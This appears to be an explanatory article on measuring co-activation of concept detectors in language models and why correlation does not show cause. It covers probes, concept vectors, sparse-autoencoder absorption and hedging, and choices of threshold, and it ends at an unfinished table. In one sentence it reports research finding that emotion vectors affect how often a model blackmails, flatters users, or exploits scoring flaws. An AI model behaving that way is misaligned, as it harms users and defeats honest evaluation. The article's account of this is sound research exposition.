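# Measuring correlations between concept representations in language models, and what they show about causes

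## Concept detectors and the difference between association and cause

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every small piece of text that might come next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have found ways to read some of these numbers as signs of a concept, for example that the text concerns medicine, that a character is afraid, or that the reply will be a refusal. They do this with a concept detector, which is any function that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for how strongly a concept is present.

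Two detectors often respond to the same texts. For example, a detector for "medical topic" and one for "hedged wording" (phrases such as "may" or "in some cases") might rise and fall together over thousands of prompts. The first concept could be causing the second inside the model, but the same pattern could also come from the choice of prompts, how the detectors were built, or chance. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

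### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write the probabilities for the next token as

$$\mathrm{softmax}(E\,h + b)$$

where $h$ is a vector that the model computes from all the text so far. The matrix $E$ and the vector $b$ turn it into one number per vocabulary entry, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

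Most current models compute $h$ with a transformer, which alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network) process each token's vector separately. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on a 2021 paper, gives the arithmetic. Each token starts as a vector $x_0$. The attention layer computes $a(x_0)$ and adds it to $x_0$, giving $x_1 = x_0 + a(x_0)$. The MLP layer does the same with $x_1$, giving $x_2 = x_1 + m(x_1)$, and the remaining layers continue the pattern. This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that a Bau Lab course page traces to the 2021 paper, Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In what follows, an activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, and $h$ is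 an activation from the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, an early layer's contribution remains in later activations unless a later layer cancels it.

The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which each concept $C_i$ has its own vector $c_i$ and the activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present, $h = \sum_i c_i$. The hypothesis is useful for measurement because, according to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), given the right direction $d$, the projection $h^\top d$ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors) should rise steadily with the presence of the concept.

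The idea that language models represent concepts as directions is better treated as an approximation than as a law. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the arguments for and against it. Neural networks consist largely of linear operations, which handle directions with little distortion, and some concepts scale along a direction over a useful range. However, several concepts can share one direction, and others lie along curved surfaces that no single direction captures. The review concludes that the strong claim, that all features are clean and universal directions, is "almost certainly false", but that the approximation remains useful for some concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that any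 such claim is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. "The medical direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction that someone found at one layer of one model with one set of texts.

Two other effects can make detectors correlate when neither concept influences the other. The first is superposition, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out as the usual explanation of how a model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. In superposition, the model stores features as directions that are not at right angles to one another, so a score for one concept picks up a little of others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the second effect, which is that a direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting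 texts may absorb whatever else happened to occur with the concept in those texts.

### Three kinds of detector and the table they fill

A probe is a detector that researchers train on labelled examples. They collect passages, mark each as medical or not, record the activations, and let a fitting procedure choose weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for medical passages and near 0 for the rest ($\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into that range). This is the linear probe, the usual kind.

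A concept vector needs no fitting, only averages. One takes the mean activation over texts with the concept, subtracts the mean over texts without it, and scores a new activation by its projection on the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad s = h^\top v$$

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built a concept detector in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" or "calm". For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from the average for each emotion, which gave one vector per emotion. Because they had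 found that factors unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the scores, they also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. They think some confounds from the dataset remain.

The choice of what to subtract from the vectors affects the correlations between their scores. Subtracting their common mean makes the vectors add up to zero, so the 171 scores on any token also add up to zero, and when one rises, the sum of the others must fall. This effect is small with 171 emotions, but with only two, the vectors would be exact opposites, and the subtraction alone would make their scores correlate at −1 on every text.

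The third kind of detector comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, give its two steps as

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

The first step turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and the second rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation from that list. Both steps are trained to make $\hat h$ accurate while keeping only a small part of $z$ active at a time, and this training doesn't change the language model. Each entry in $z$ is called a latent. The latent's value is its score, and its column in $W_d$ is its direction.

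Latents do not come with labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. Marcílio-Jr and Eler studied 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2. For each latent, they collected the 16 contexts in which it was most active and had another language model, GPT5-mini, write a short description. It described one latent as references to keyboard keys and shortcuts. Such a description is a guess from the strongest examples, whereas a probe or a concept vector starts from a concept that somebody chose beforehand. *High-Dimensional Random Projection* points to growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simple linear baselines, so latents are not necessarily better detectors just because nobody chose their concepts in advance.

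Whichever kind of detector they use, researchers end up with a table that has one row per prompt and one column per detector. Joint activation means that two detectors respond on the same row. The rows may also be passages or single tokens, and the choice affects the result, since two detectors can respond in the same prompt without ever responding on the same token. Sofroniew and colleagues, for one test, took their scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. A toy version with invented scores, all taken at the last token of the prompt, might look like this:

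| Prompt | Medical topic | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen for a cold? | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| How much aspirin thins the blood? | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| List the bones of the hand. | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Will house prices fall next year? | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Which is the longest river in Africa? | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Convert 30 miles to kilometres. | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If a score above 1 counts as a response, the "hedged wording" detector responds to two of the three medical prompts and one of the three others. Six prompts are too few to prove anything, but a real study has the same form with thousands of prompts.

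### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels by the kind of information needed to answer them.

The lowest level is association, $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that one has observed $x$. In the toy table, the probability of hedged wording is one half overall and two thirds among the medical prompts. The table can only show associations like this, however many rows it has. A detector's output by itself also shows only association. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as "fundamentally correlational", and Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, summarize the warning as "Decodable ≠ used", meaning that a probe can recover information from an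 activation even if no later layer uses that information.

Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, is the second level. The notation $do(x)$ means that someone set $x$ to a value instead of waiting for it to occur. In a language model, an intervention sets part of the computation to a chosen value and runs the rest as usual. The two common forms are steering, which adds a concept vector to the activation or raises a latent, and ablation, which removes a latent, a direction or a component, for example by setting it to zero. In the running example, one would take the question about the African river, add the medical vector at some layer, and see whether the "hedged wording" score rises at a later layer. At the same layer, the score could rise simply because the two directions overlap. Unlike a correlation, the effect of an intervention can be asymmetric. Raising "medical topic" might raise "hedged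 wording" even if raising "hedged wording" leaves "medical topic" unchanged.

Pearl says that passive observation cannot answer questions at this level, "regardless of how big the data". *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) gives a general theorem that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels unanswered. An experiment can answer them, and so can assumptions about how the variables influence one another, though the answers then depend on those assumptions.

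The third level is the counterfactual. Both detectors responded to the ibuprofen prompt, and a counterfactual question about it is whether the hedging would have been absent without the medical topic. Pearl writes such questions as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have occurred had $X$ been $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ were actually observed. These questions are hard to answer in medicine because nobody can take a patient who received a drug and repeat the same week without it.

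Researchers can run a language model again on the same prompt. The computation involves no chance until the model chooses the next token, so a second run with the medical direction removed shows what the other score would have been for that prompt and that method of removal. The method matters because setting the medical component to zero can give a different score than setting it to its average over non-medical prompts.

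Generating text involves chance. Ravfogel and colleagues separate the random part of the computation from the fixed part. They add a random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each token's logit and pick the token with the largest total, which gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "may" and 1.5 for "will", and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 2.3 and 1.7, so the model writes "may". If removing the medical topic lowers the logit of "may" to 1.2, the same random numbers give totals of 1.5 and 1.7, so this sentence would have had "will". Fresh random numbers could produce either word, so using them would show how often the model hedges after the edit, which is a question of the second level, but not what would have happened to this sentence.

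Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two descriptions of the sampling can imply the same result for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They choose their description partly because it has precedent in the study of human decisions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more cautious and regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision.

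Joshi and colleagues also show how easily researchers can claim more than their evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim a causal effect under the conditions tested, but not that the activations are *the* mechanism of refusal. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this to the young field's unsettled vocabulary, and the findings themselves may be sound. Verbs such as "encodes" can be read as causal even when the writer didn't mean them that way.

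### What a causal claim is about, and who needs one

"Medical topics cause hedging" can be a claim about the world, the training data, or the model's computation. As a claim about the world, it can mean that people describe illness carefully because illness is uncertain. As a claim about the data, it might mean that publishers attach disclaimers to medical pages regardless of the facts of the illness. As a claim about the computation, it means that a stronger medical component in the activation produces a stronger hedging component in later layers. Testing the first claim would require varying what doctors face, and testing the second would require changing the texts and training the model again. To test the third, one edits an activation and runs the remaining layers. The detectors and interventions described above provide direct evidence only about the model's computation.

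Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a model which learns to predict what people write probably benefits from representing their emotions, because a frustrated customer and a satisfied one will write different things next. By the same reasoning, a regularity in the world can pass into texts and, through training, into a model. But the model may learn only two detectors that respond to the same words, with neither affecting the other. Later training can also create a link that the original texts lacked, such as one between medical questions and caveats if developers teach an assistant to add caveats to every medical answer.

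The terminology does not clarify the difference between association and cause. Joshi and colleagues explain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for any meaningful piece of information in a model's activations, without committing to where it came from. They contrast this with causal representation learning, a neighbouring field whose researchers start from the hidden factors that generated the data and study when those factors can be recovered.

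Whether anyone needs the causal claim depends on the use. Someone who monitors a running model for signs of trouble can rely on an association, provided that the new prompts resemble those on which it held. An auditor usually also wants to know what produces the behaviour. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors influence how often their model resorts to blackmail, flatters the user, or exploits flaws in a task's scoring. A pragmatic school, which Joshi and colleagues associate with Neel Nanda and others, would judge methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks and worry less about causes. Joshi and colleagues reply that probes fail when the distribution of texts shifts, and that edits to a model stop working when someone rephrases the question. They argue that one cannot tell when a method will fail without knowing why it worked.

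Steering is the most demanding use because it should change one concept without changing the others. Selectivity is the degree to which it does so. Ravfogel and colleagues tested common interventions on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and found that edits aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender. An engineer can use a table of joint activation to guess where such side effects might occur, but not to determine which of the correlated concepts will change.

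## Checking each detector before comparing two

A table of joint activation is informative about two concepts only if each detector responds to its own concept. A detector that also responds to the other concept can produce a correlation that the model doesn't have. One that misses some cases of its own concept can hide a correlation or reverse its sign. Both faults are common, and a detector with either can still classify most texts correctly.

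### Concepts that occur together in the training examples

Suppose that researchers build a "medical topic" vector from a set of texts, half of them medical. Hedged wording occurs in 70% of the medical texts and 20% of the others. Suppose also that the model has a separate direction for each concept, $u_M$ for medical topic and $u_H$ for hedging, both of length 1 and at right angles, and adds a direction to the activation whenever its concept is present. The mean activation is then $u_M + 0.7\,u_H$ over the medical texts and $0.2\,u_H$ over the others, and the concept vector is the difference:

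$$v_M = u_M + (0.7 - 0.2)\,u_H = u_M + 0.5\,u_H$$

The medical vector therefore contains half a unit of hedging. By the same calculation, a hedging vector from the same texts contains about half a unit of medical topic. If researchers apply both vectors to new texts in which each concept occurs half the time, independently of the other, the two scores still correlate at about 0.8. Real activations contain much more than these two concepts, which would change the figure.

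In general, the amount of hedging in the medical vector is $P(H \mid M) - P(H \mid \text{not } M)$, the difference in how often hedging occurs with and without the medical topic. It is zero only if hedging is equally common in both groups.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this mixing in image-recognition networks. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together in its pictures of men, and the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions. Attributes that rarely occur together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", can have opposed vectors. When they added the "necktie" vector to an image generator's representation of a face, the person in the new picture had a necktie, but sometimes also a mustache or eyeglasses.

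Those edited faces are only a few examples, but the same researchers also controlled the correlation in an experiment. They printed a timestamp on some photographs and added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. By the formula above, the timestamp vector should contain 0.4 units of "white box". When they mapped which parts of a photograph raised the timestamp score, the map highlighted the box as well as the timestamp.

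Their remedy is to train all the vectors together, with a penalty for any pair that is not at right angles. On CelebA, and on artificial pictures of birds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had the same tail, this brought the vectors close to right angles, and on average they separated pictures almost as well as before. Some concepts lost more accuracy than others ("young" lost the most in one network), and a very heavy penalty ruined the vectors. The penalty is also a problem for measuring correlations, because the model's own directions for two concepts may really overlap, and the penalty would remove that overlap. Balancing the training examples avoids this problem.

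High accuracy does little to rule out such mixing. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this by deliberately training probes on wrong examples for 148 kinds of object, using the image classifier ResNet50. For the concept "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as horses. They trained a second probe with these 50 mistakes as its examples of "horse", and tested both probes on the same 200 new pictures, half of which contained horses.

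The second probe's training examples included no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way still classified 74% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for each concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

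Part of this resemblance follows from the procedure, since the second probe's examples were pictures with high scores on the first. A more direct test in the same paper replaced the background of each test picture with a random one. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for ordinary probes, and from 80.4% to 53.5% for concept vectors built from mean differences. It fell much less, from 63.3% to 59.0%, for probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had trained to respond at the object's own location, so any general difficulty in recognising an object pasted into a new scene probably explains little of the larger falls.

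Accuracy on the training examples is even less informative. All 148 ordinary probes classified their own training pictures perfectly, because when an activation has far more entries than there are examples, many directions separate two small groups. Adding examples helps a probe more than a concept vector. Training can adjust a probe's weights in response to a picture of a horse without a pasture, but one such exception among a hundred examples barely changes the average behind a concept vector.

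Both studies used images, but the calculation with averages applies to any activations. In text, the "background" might be a document's genre, length or source. If the medical examples came from an encyclopedia and the non-medical ones from a web forum, the detector would respond partly to encyclopedic style.

### Latents that miss cases of their own concept

SAEs need no labels, so they avoid the problem of badly matched examples for a concept. But their training depends on which concepts occur together, and this can distort correlations in a different way.

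Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated the most serious distortion with artificial activations built from four known features. The features were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the activations and each of the others in 5%, and every activation was the sum of the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature exactly.

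They then changed one thing. Feature 1 still occurred in 5% of activations, but only when feature 0 was also present. Feature 0 is then called the parent and feature 1 the child, like "medical topic" and "drug dosage", if every text about dosage is also a medical text. After training on these activations, the child's latent was active whenever the child was present, as it should be. But the parent's latent was active only when the parent was present *without* the child. In 1,000 activations, the results would look like this:

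| Features present | Number of activations | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parent, no child | 750 | off | off |
| Parent only | 200 | on | off |
| Parent and child | 50 | off | on |

The cause is the penalty that keeps few latents active. In the usual form, an SAE's training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the summed strengths of the active latents. Suppose every latent's direction has length 1. Two latents of strength 1, for a total of 2, can reconstruct an activation that contains both parent and child. A single latent that points halfway between the two features can do the same with a strength of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single latent, which has the smaller penalty. The direction of the child's latent then combines parent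 and child, and the parent's latent has to stay off whenever the child is present.

This fault, called feature absorption, reverses the sign of the correlation. The two latents are never active together, even though the child feature never occurs without the parent feature. The phi coefficient, the Pearson correlation of two on/off variables, is about 0.40 for the features and −0.11 for the latents. Someone who looked only at the latents would conclude that the two concepts exclude each other.

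Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They chose the concept "this token starts with S" because the right answer is known for every token. One latent in an early layer looked like a good detector. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its responses that are right with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was off for the token "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on this token, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

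An ablation showed that the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent. Setting this latent to zero changed the model's preference for the right first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the component was removed from the latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model still had the information that "short" starts with S, and only the detector had missed it.

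They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma 2 2B and some they trained themselves on two other small models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once. They counted a case only if the main latent was completely off and one other latent clearly dominated, so the true rate is probably higher than they reported.

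To check a latent for absorption, one can train a probe on labelled examples of the same concept and list the texts where the probe correctly detects the concept but the latent is inactive. If the same few specific latents are active on those texts, they have probably absorbed the concept. The probe must pass its own checks first.

#### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

Making the SAE narrower, so that it has no latent left for the child, reduces absorption but causes another fault, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied it in *Feature Hedging* with a single latent and two features. In one case, the child was present in 20% of the activations that contained the parent and never occurred without it. The latent's direction included a child component about a quarter as large as the parent's, although ideally it would match only the parent.

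The latent tilts towards the child because this lowers the average squared error. A latent pointing exactly along the parent reconstructs the parent-only activations perfectly but misses the child in the other 20%, which gives an average error of 0.20. Turning it about 13 degrees towards the child adds a small error to the parent-only 80% and removes a larger one from the 20%, so the average falls to about 0.15. The child's component is then 0.24 times the parent's, close to the value in the experiment.

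Feature hedging can also occur between features that aren't parent and child. In one case, the second feature occurred in 20% of the activations with the first feature and 10% of those without it. The latent mixed the two features when the sparsity penalty was weak but not when it was strong. When the percentages were swapped, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first one exactly.

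The scores of a latent of this kind reflect correlations in the SAE's training text. If medical topics and hedged wording often occurred together in that text, a "medical topic" latent may respond weakly to hedged wording on any subject. It would then correlate with a hedging detector even on prompts where the two concepts are independent. If two concepts rarely occurred together in the training text, the error has the opposite sign.

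To measure hedging in SAEs for real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones now represent, the old latents' directions should shift along the new ones. The researchers compared this shift with what random directions would give, and also continued training the original SAE as a control. For Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 had some. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both problems.

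#### One concept spread over many latents

A concept can also be split among several latents. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the absorption study found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Each is easy to interpret, but no token starts with both, so the two latents appear to exclude each other even though they detect parts of one concept. To detect such splits, the study trained a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. It counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

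Splitting is worse for concepts that vary continuously. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at the names of the months in Mistral-7B, a language model whose activations for them form a ring in calendar order. A ring lies in a plane and needs two dimensions, whereas each latent has only one direction. If only one latent can be active at a time, 16 evenly spaced directions are needed to bring every point of a circle within 20% of its radius, and 32 to bring every point within 10%. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version, in which a concept that fills $d$ dimensions, reconstructed with at most $k < d$ latents at a time, needs at least

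$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions. Here $t$ is the length of the activation, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For the circle, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so halving the allowed error doubles the minimum number of directions.

If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction, but extra directions still lower the sparsity penalty. As with absorption, this is because one latent that points straight at an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two that reach it at an angle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for the penalty on summed strengths but not for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active.

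In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 latents that responded to month names. Their own method, which gives each unit several directions instead of one, needed 8 units for the same selection. The counts are not directly comparable because each of their units can hold more than a latent can, but 77 latents is clearly a lot for twelve words.

Latents that share a concept can correlate positively or negatively. If two have nearly parallel directions, they may respond to the same month names, so a strong correlation between them comes from measuring one concept twice. Latents on opposite sides of the ring of months may never respond together, and the correlation of either one with another concept, such as "holidays", covers only part of the year. It is better to combine such latents into one score before measuring correlations, for example the length of their summed contribution to the activation.

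### Detectors that respond to wording

Some detectors respond to words that usually accompany a concept, and may do so even when the concept is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether this is true of latents that other researchers would call "reasoning features". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they sampled 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, and kept the 100 latents whose peak activation differed most between the two groups. This is a common way to find such latents.

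For each latent, they then looked up the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried several methods, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting them along with the words that usually come before them. Adding a few tokens doesn't turn web text into reasoning, so a true reasoning detector should not respond to the change. Between 45% and 90% of the latents did respond, depending on the combination.

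That range includes effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation and is based on the strongest result from all the ways of inserting tokens, which makes finding an effect more likely. But large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, were also common, occurring in 23% to 66% of the latents in the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail.

Many of the remaining latents might have depended on longer patterns, so Ma and colleagues ran a different test on 248 of them. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the texts and tokens on which each latent was most active and had it propose what the latent detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning, and it counted if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase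 of a reasoning text, and it counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning detector, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false detectors with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not reasoning followed.

This test is strict enough that a detector that is right on nearly all natural texts could still fail it, because Gemini had ten rounds to write counterexamples and also made the final classification. The latents may therefore still be useful on ordinary text, but the result shows that a large difference in activation between reasoning and other texts is not enough to name a latent "reasoning". Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the model represents reasoning through many latents together.

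They give a possible explanation for why SAEs might detect wording more readily than reasoning. Reasoning takes many forms, so it may be spread thinly over many directions in the activation, while a word like "wait" always adds to the same one. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty reduces every component by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose the cue word has a component of 1, and the rest of the reasoning has the same norm but is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. If the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each component, the cue word's component falls to 0.7 and almost all of the others become zero.

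Detectors that respond to particular words correlate whenever those words occur together. If latents labeled "reasoning" and "mathematics" both respond to the phrase "We are given", they will both be active on any text that contains it, including a legal notice.

### Tests to run before measuring

The first precaution for a probe or a concept vector is to balance the training examples. In the running example, this means using equal numbers of four kinds of text: medical with hedging, medical without hedging, non-medical with hedging and non-medical without hedging. The difference in the formula above is then zero, and so is the share of hedging in the medical vector. Some combinations will be rare in natural text, so researchers may have to write examples or edit existing texts. If they edit texts, they should do so in all four groups, or the detector may learn to recognise the editing. Balancing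 only protects against the concepts that researchers thought to balance. It also isn't possible for an SAE already trained on general text, so checking its latents depends more on the tests that follow.

The second test uses new texts, including some that have one concept without the other. Suppose that 90% of the test texts have either both concepts or neither. A detector that responds only to hedging would then classify 90% of the texts correctly as medical or not medical, and get the other 10% wrong. One should therefore report accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of the two concepts, and judge the detector by the worst. The toy table in the previous section has two prompts with only one of the concepts. The one about the bones of the hand is medical without hedging, and the one about house prices has hedging but is not medical. The "medical topic" detector scored 3.0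 on the first and 0.3 on the second, so it passes, as far as two prompts can show.

Counterexamples are a harder test, because someone writes them to make the detector fail. For "medical topic", some use medical words in other senses, as in "a patient gardener with a healthy dose of luck", and the detector should score low on them. Others describe an illness without the usual words, as in "my head has been pounding since Tuesday", and the detector should score high. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that one could also train language-model probes to ignore changes in spelling, capitalization or language. They warn that a test with the same changes then loses its value, so the counterexamples should differ from anything in the training.

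Finally, researchers should retrain the detectors with new random seeds, using a fresh sample of examples for probes and concept vectors, and recompute the correlation each time. When a probe can separate its training examples perfectly, many directions do equally well, and the one that training finds can depend on the fitting procedure. If the correlation changes a lot between runs, it reflects the detectors more than the model. Retraining an SAE also changes the order of its latents, so researchers have to match them between runs by their directions or by the texts that activate them. Varying the SAE's width and sparsity penalty is also useful, since absorption and hedging depend on them.

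Agreement between runs doesn't show that a detector is right. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeated their background test five times, and the accuracy of the ordinary probes stayed within about half a percentage point of 55.1%. The training pictures led the probes to rely on the background in every run.

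## Measuring joint activation and testing it against chance

Researchers can measure joint activation by running two detectors on the same texts and counting how often both respond. The count depends on the concepts, the texts, how the researchers combine many token scores into one, and the threshold they set for counting a detector as on. Some of these choices can make two unrelated detectors correlate.

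### Which prompts, which layer, which tokens

A correlation between concepts depends on the prompts as well as the model. If every prompt is medical, "medical topic" is always on and cannot correlate with anything. In a mixed collection, two concepts can correlate because texts from the same source tend to contain both. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the language model Llama 3.3 70B over 5,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and recorded which SAE latents were active in each. Latents for questions and answers often occurred together with latents for software, in discussions in the style of StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Biographical latents often occurred together with latents for category labels, in Wikipedia articles that list their categories. Both correlations are real,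 but they reflect the contents of the Pile and might vanish in a collection without these two sites. It is therefore safest to measure correlations on a sample of the prompts to which the conclusion will apply.

The layer affects how well each detector works. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared scores on tokens that people had labelled with a concept against scores on tokens from samples without it. In early layers the two sets of scores overlapped considerably. On one collection of labelled images, the share of concept tokens that scored above 98% of the tokens from samples without the concept rose with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, at about 40%. A weak correlation in an early layer may therefore only mean that the detectors are poor there. Researchers should choose the layer by testing the detectors on labelled texts before they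 look at any correlation. If they instead try all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and report the highest correlation, they are more likely to report one that arose by chance.

Models also read tokens that are not part of the text, such as a marker for the beginning of a document. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that this marker caused strong joint activation among latents in Gemma 2 2B, and excluded such tokens from their counts. Suppose that in 200 documents, two latents are each active on a total of 100 ordinary tokens, but never on the same token. If both are also active on every opening marker, at least one is active on 400 tokens, and both are active on 200 of these, all of them markers. Pooling by prompt makes this worse, because both latents would then count as active in every prompt.

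Two detectors can respond in the same prompt but never on the same token, so the unit of analysis must match the claim. Testing a claim about what happens at one position in the text requires token counts, while testing whether a model hedges its medical answers requires one row of data per prompt.

The longer the unit of text, the more likely a rare detector is to respond somewhere in it. A detector that responds to a random 0.2% of tokens will respond at least once in 63% of 500-token documents. If the documents differ in length, this alone produces a correlation. Suppose two such detectors are independent, and half of the documents have 100 tokens and half have 900. Each detector responds at least once in 18% of the short documents and 83% of the long ones, and across the whole collection their phi coefficient is 0.43. Cutting every text to the same length removes this effect.

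### From token scores to on and off

If the data has one row per prompt, the researcher has to combine each prompt's token scores into a single number. The mean dilutes a brief mention in a long prompt. The last token's score depends on whether attention layers have carried the information to the end. The maximum catches a brief mention, but a single stray token can make it high, and it rises with prompt length.

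Goldberg and colleagues compared these options on labelled data. With linear detectors in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and short texts labelled for emotion, the maximum gave an F1 score of 0.45. The mean gave 0.28 and the last token 0.21, hardly better than a token picked at random (0.19). The maximum also did best on their two other text collections, one of them student essays. The maximum worked because the reliable signal was in a few very high scores. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of the scores on concept tokens passed the threshold, and a lower threshold admitted more noise than signal. The threshold made little difference for SAE latents, probably because their training already suppresses most weak responses.

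The six-prompt toy table in the first section shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. The Pearson correlation of the raw scores is 0.50. If a score above 1 counts as "on" for both detectors, phi is 0.33. Raising the threshold for "hedged wording" to 2.4 brings phi to 0, and raising it to 2.6 brings it to 0.45. With thousands of prompts the jumps are smaller, but a researcher who tries several thresholds and keeps the best can still inflate the result. A better method is to fix the threshold using labelled texts, then report the correlation at a few nearby values as well. If a detector's scores can be negative, the researcher also has to decide which scores count as "on". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats its overlap measurements with three definitions: any nonzero score, only positive scores, and only negative scores.

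### Four measures and one table

Suppose that 1,000 prompts give this result, with A for "medical topic" and B for "hedged wording":

| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
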